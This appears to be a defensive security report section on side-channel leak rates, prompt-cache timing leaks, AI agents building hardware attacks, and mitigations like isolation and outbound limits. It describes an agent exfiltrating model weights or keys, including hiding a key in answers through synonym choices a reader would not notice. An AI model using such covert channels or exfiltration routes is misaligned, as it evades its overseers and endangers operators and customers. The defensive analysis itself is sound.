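### How long a leak takes

Whether a side channel threatens an AI system depends largely on the size of the secret. To leak B bytes at r bits per second takes

t = 8B / r

seconds. The table uses two rates that researchers have measured. One is the 12 bits per second of the 2026 attack on Cloudflare Workers. The other is the 17 KB per second of the fastest Training Solo exploit, which read kernel memory on an Intel chip without the later patches. Neither includes the time needed to find the secret in memory.

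| Secret | Size | At 12 bits per second | At 17 KB per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 256-bit key | 32 bytes | 21 seconds | 2 milliseconds |
| Two-page prompt | 6,000 bytes | 67 minutes | 0.4 seconds |
| Model weights | 1 terabyte | 21,000 years | 22 months |

The figure for the key assumes that every bit is read correctly, but the Cloudflare attack was 99.16% accurate on average. If that accuracy applies to each bit independently, the chance of reading all 256 bits correctly in one pass is 0.9916²⁵⁶, or about 12%. Reading the key three times and taking the majority for each bit raises the chance to about 95% and takes 64 seconds.

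An attacker could steal weights faster by leaking a different part from each of many machines that hold a copy. A thousand machines leaking 12 bits per second each would still need 21 years, but a hundred leaking 17 KB per second each would need only about a week. Someone who can run code on many servers could therefore steal even the weights if the processors are old and unpatched.

Even so, a slow leak mainly endangers small secrets, and a small secret may give the attacker a faster way to steal a large one. If the 256-bit key gives access to the storage system that holds the weights, the attacker can steal the key in a minute and then download a terabyte in about two and a quarter hours over an ordinary one-gigabit-per-second connection. Operators should therefore assess the risk of losing a key by what the key gives access to.

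This arithmetic applies only to leaks. An attacker who gains access to memory through a fault can read it at normal speed. GPUBreach, the 2026 Rowhammer attack, read a language model's weights directly from GPU memory after taking over the page tables. Sending out the full 48 GB held by the card in that study would take a little over an hour at 100 megabits per second. Weights are therefore much more exposed to memory faults than to cache timing, and a model's size offers little protection once an attacker controls the GPU.

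### Leaks from a shared inference server

An inference server runs a trained model and answers requests, often from many customers at once. It can leak information about their prompts even if no customer can run code on it. Before a language model writes an answer, it processes the prompt as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Servers commonly save the results and reuse them when a later prompt begins with the same tokens, so the answer starts sooner.

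If customers share these saved results, an attacker can send a guess at the beginning of someone else's prompt and time the answer. If the server needs 0.2 milliseconds per token, a 500-token match saves 100 milliseconds, far more than the 0.17 milliseconds of noise in the remote clock that the Cloudflare attack used. A busy server adds more noise, and the attacker gets only one clean measurement per guess because the server saves the results for the guess too.

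This method is better at confirming guesses than at reading unknown text. If the server reuses results only in complete blocks of 16 tokens and the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁸⁰ possible blocks, far too many to try. But many prompts follow a template. If attackers know the text of a medical form and want to learn which of 500 diagnoses a customer entered, they need at most 500 requests.

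A proof that the server sends each customer only their own answers would not rule out this leak, because the proof does not cover when the answers arrive. The operator can stop the leak by keeping separate saved results for each customer. The server then has to repeat some work, but customers can still safely share the results for text that is already public, such as standard instructions at the beginning of every prompt.

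Many AI services send an answer a few tokens at a time. Encryption hides the words but normally not the size and timing of each message, which may reveal something about the answer's subject to someone watching the network. The service can reduce this leak by sending larger batches, which slows the response, or by adding padding, which increases network traffic.

### How well AI agents carry out such attacks

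Attacks on hardware used to require rare expertise. AI agents have reduced this barrier, at least for attacks that researchers have already published.

*uGen* (Dipta, Tiemann and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of cooperating AI agents that writes demonstrations of known microarchitectural attacks, so that defenders can test whether a machine is vulnerable. With the best of the three models tried for each attack, the success rate was 100% for Spectre variant 1 and 80% for Prime+Probe. One working demonstration cost $1.25 and took less than four minutes.

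The agents needed a lot of help. On an Arm server processor, a single agent without the researchers' added reference material failed in all ten attempts, while the complete system succeeded in seven. An attempt succeeded if it recovered at least half of the secret bytes. The study used models released in 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may need less help. But reproducing a known attack against a test program is much easier than finding a new flaw or stealing a real key from a busy server.

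AI agents can also find new side channels in software. In *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched Apple's iOS for information that an app without special permissions could use to spy on a user. Their system found 39 previously unreported measurements. Combined with known ones, these identified which of 100 apps was in use with 98.1% accuracy; without the known ones, accuracy was 95.0%. These channels use information that the operating system makes available to apps. The study did not look for flaws in the processor, so it does not show whether agents can discover new microarchitectural attacks.

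Anthropic reported in December 2026 that its models had found flaws in two components that other defences rely on. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, the models found more than 100 bugs in the Linux BPF verifier. They also found a flaw in Caliptra, a component that checks the firmware a chip loads. The flaw could have let the chip run unverified firmware. Before the report appeared, developers had fixed the Caliptra flaw and the one BPF bug that Anthropic described in detail.

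Anthropic also tested its models on 21 known bugs. Given only the source code, Claude Mythos 5 found 11 of them by reviewing the code and 8 by trying to write an informal proof that the code was correct. When it was also given the rule the code should follow, it found 20 by review and all 21 by informal proof. Working out the right rule was therefore the hard part for the model, just as writing the right specification is for people who verify software.

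All of these bugs were mistakes in software or firmware logic, the kind that verification can eliminate. Proofs therefore become more valuable as AI gets better at finding bugs. Attackers will also have more reason to look at the hardware once this makes ordinary bugs in a sandbox scarce.

### Reducing dependence on unproved assumptions

Operators can make hardware assumptions matter less by arranging their systems so that a leak or fault exposes little.

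| Measure | Cost | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A dedicated machine for untrusted code | Unused capacity and slower start-up | Anything secret on that machine, and attacks over the network |
| No valuable secrets on the host | An extra service to hold the keys, and a delay for each request | Misuse of that service, and theft of data that the task itself needs |
| Separate processor cores | Idle cores or hardware threads | Shared caches, the memory bus and Rowhammer |
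| Error-correcting memory | On the GPUs that researchers tested, up to 10% of speed and about 6% of memory | Multiple bit flips, and all leaks |
| Limited outbound traffic | Less useful agents, and work to maintain the list of permitted connections | Small secrets hidden in permitted messages |

Running untrusted code on a dedicated machine removes the most assumptions, because the code shares no cache, predictor or memory with anything valuable. A task that uses a tenth of a server can cost up to ten times as much if it has the whole server to itself. Operators can reduce this cost by putting several tasks on one machine if none of them holds data that must be kept from the others. They also need to erase and restart the machine before giving it to someone else.

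The machine that runs a model has to hold the model's weights, so operators can't keep every secret off it. But the code an AI agent writes can run on a separate machine. An agent that exploits a hardware flaw there won't find the weights or other customers' prompts. Sending commands to the separate machine adds little delay compared with the time the model takes to write them. The software that passes commands between the machines is a good candidate for a proof, since it can be short and every attack on the model's machine would have to go through it.

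The same approach works for credentials. As with LeakLess, a separate service can add them to the agent's requests, so the agent never sees them. The agent can still ask the service to do something harmful, so the service has to limit what each agent may request. A credential that expires after a few minutes also helps, but an attacker reading 12 bits per second can get a 256-bit credential in less than half a minute.

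Running different programs on separate cores is worthwhile when they have to share a machine. It prevents attacks that require the attacker and victim to share a core, including StackWarp and the Transient Scheduler Attacks. It doesn't stop attacks through the cache that all cores share, such as the one that recovered a GnuPG key, unless the system also partitions that cache.

Error correction is worth its overhead even though GPUThor defeated it on one card, because it slows such attacks and operators who monitor its error counts can notice signs of them.

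Limits on outbound traffic protect large secrets well. If an agent's machine can send out only one gigabyte a day, copying a terabyte of weights takes 1,000 days. Blocking connections to outside computers also removes the remote clock that the Cloudflare attack needed. But almost any permitted message can carry a key. An agent could encode a 256-bit key in an answer by choosing between two synonyms 256 times, which would take about 2,560 words at one choice every ten words. A limit on volume can't prevent this, and a human reader probably wouldn't notice it.

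These measures help against an agent or another customer, but not against the host's operator, who decides whether to apply them and can remove them without telling anyone.
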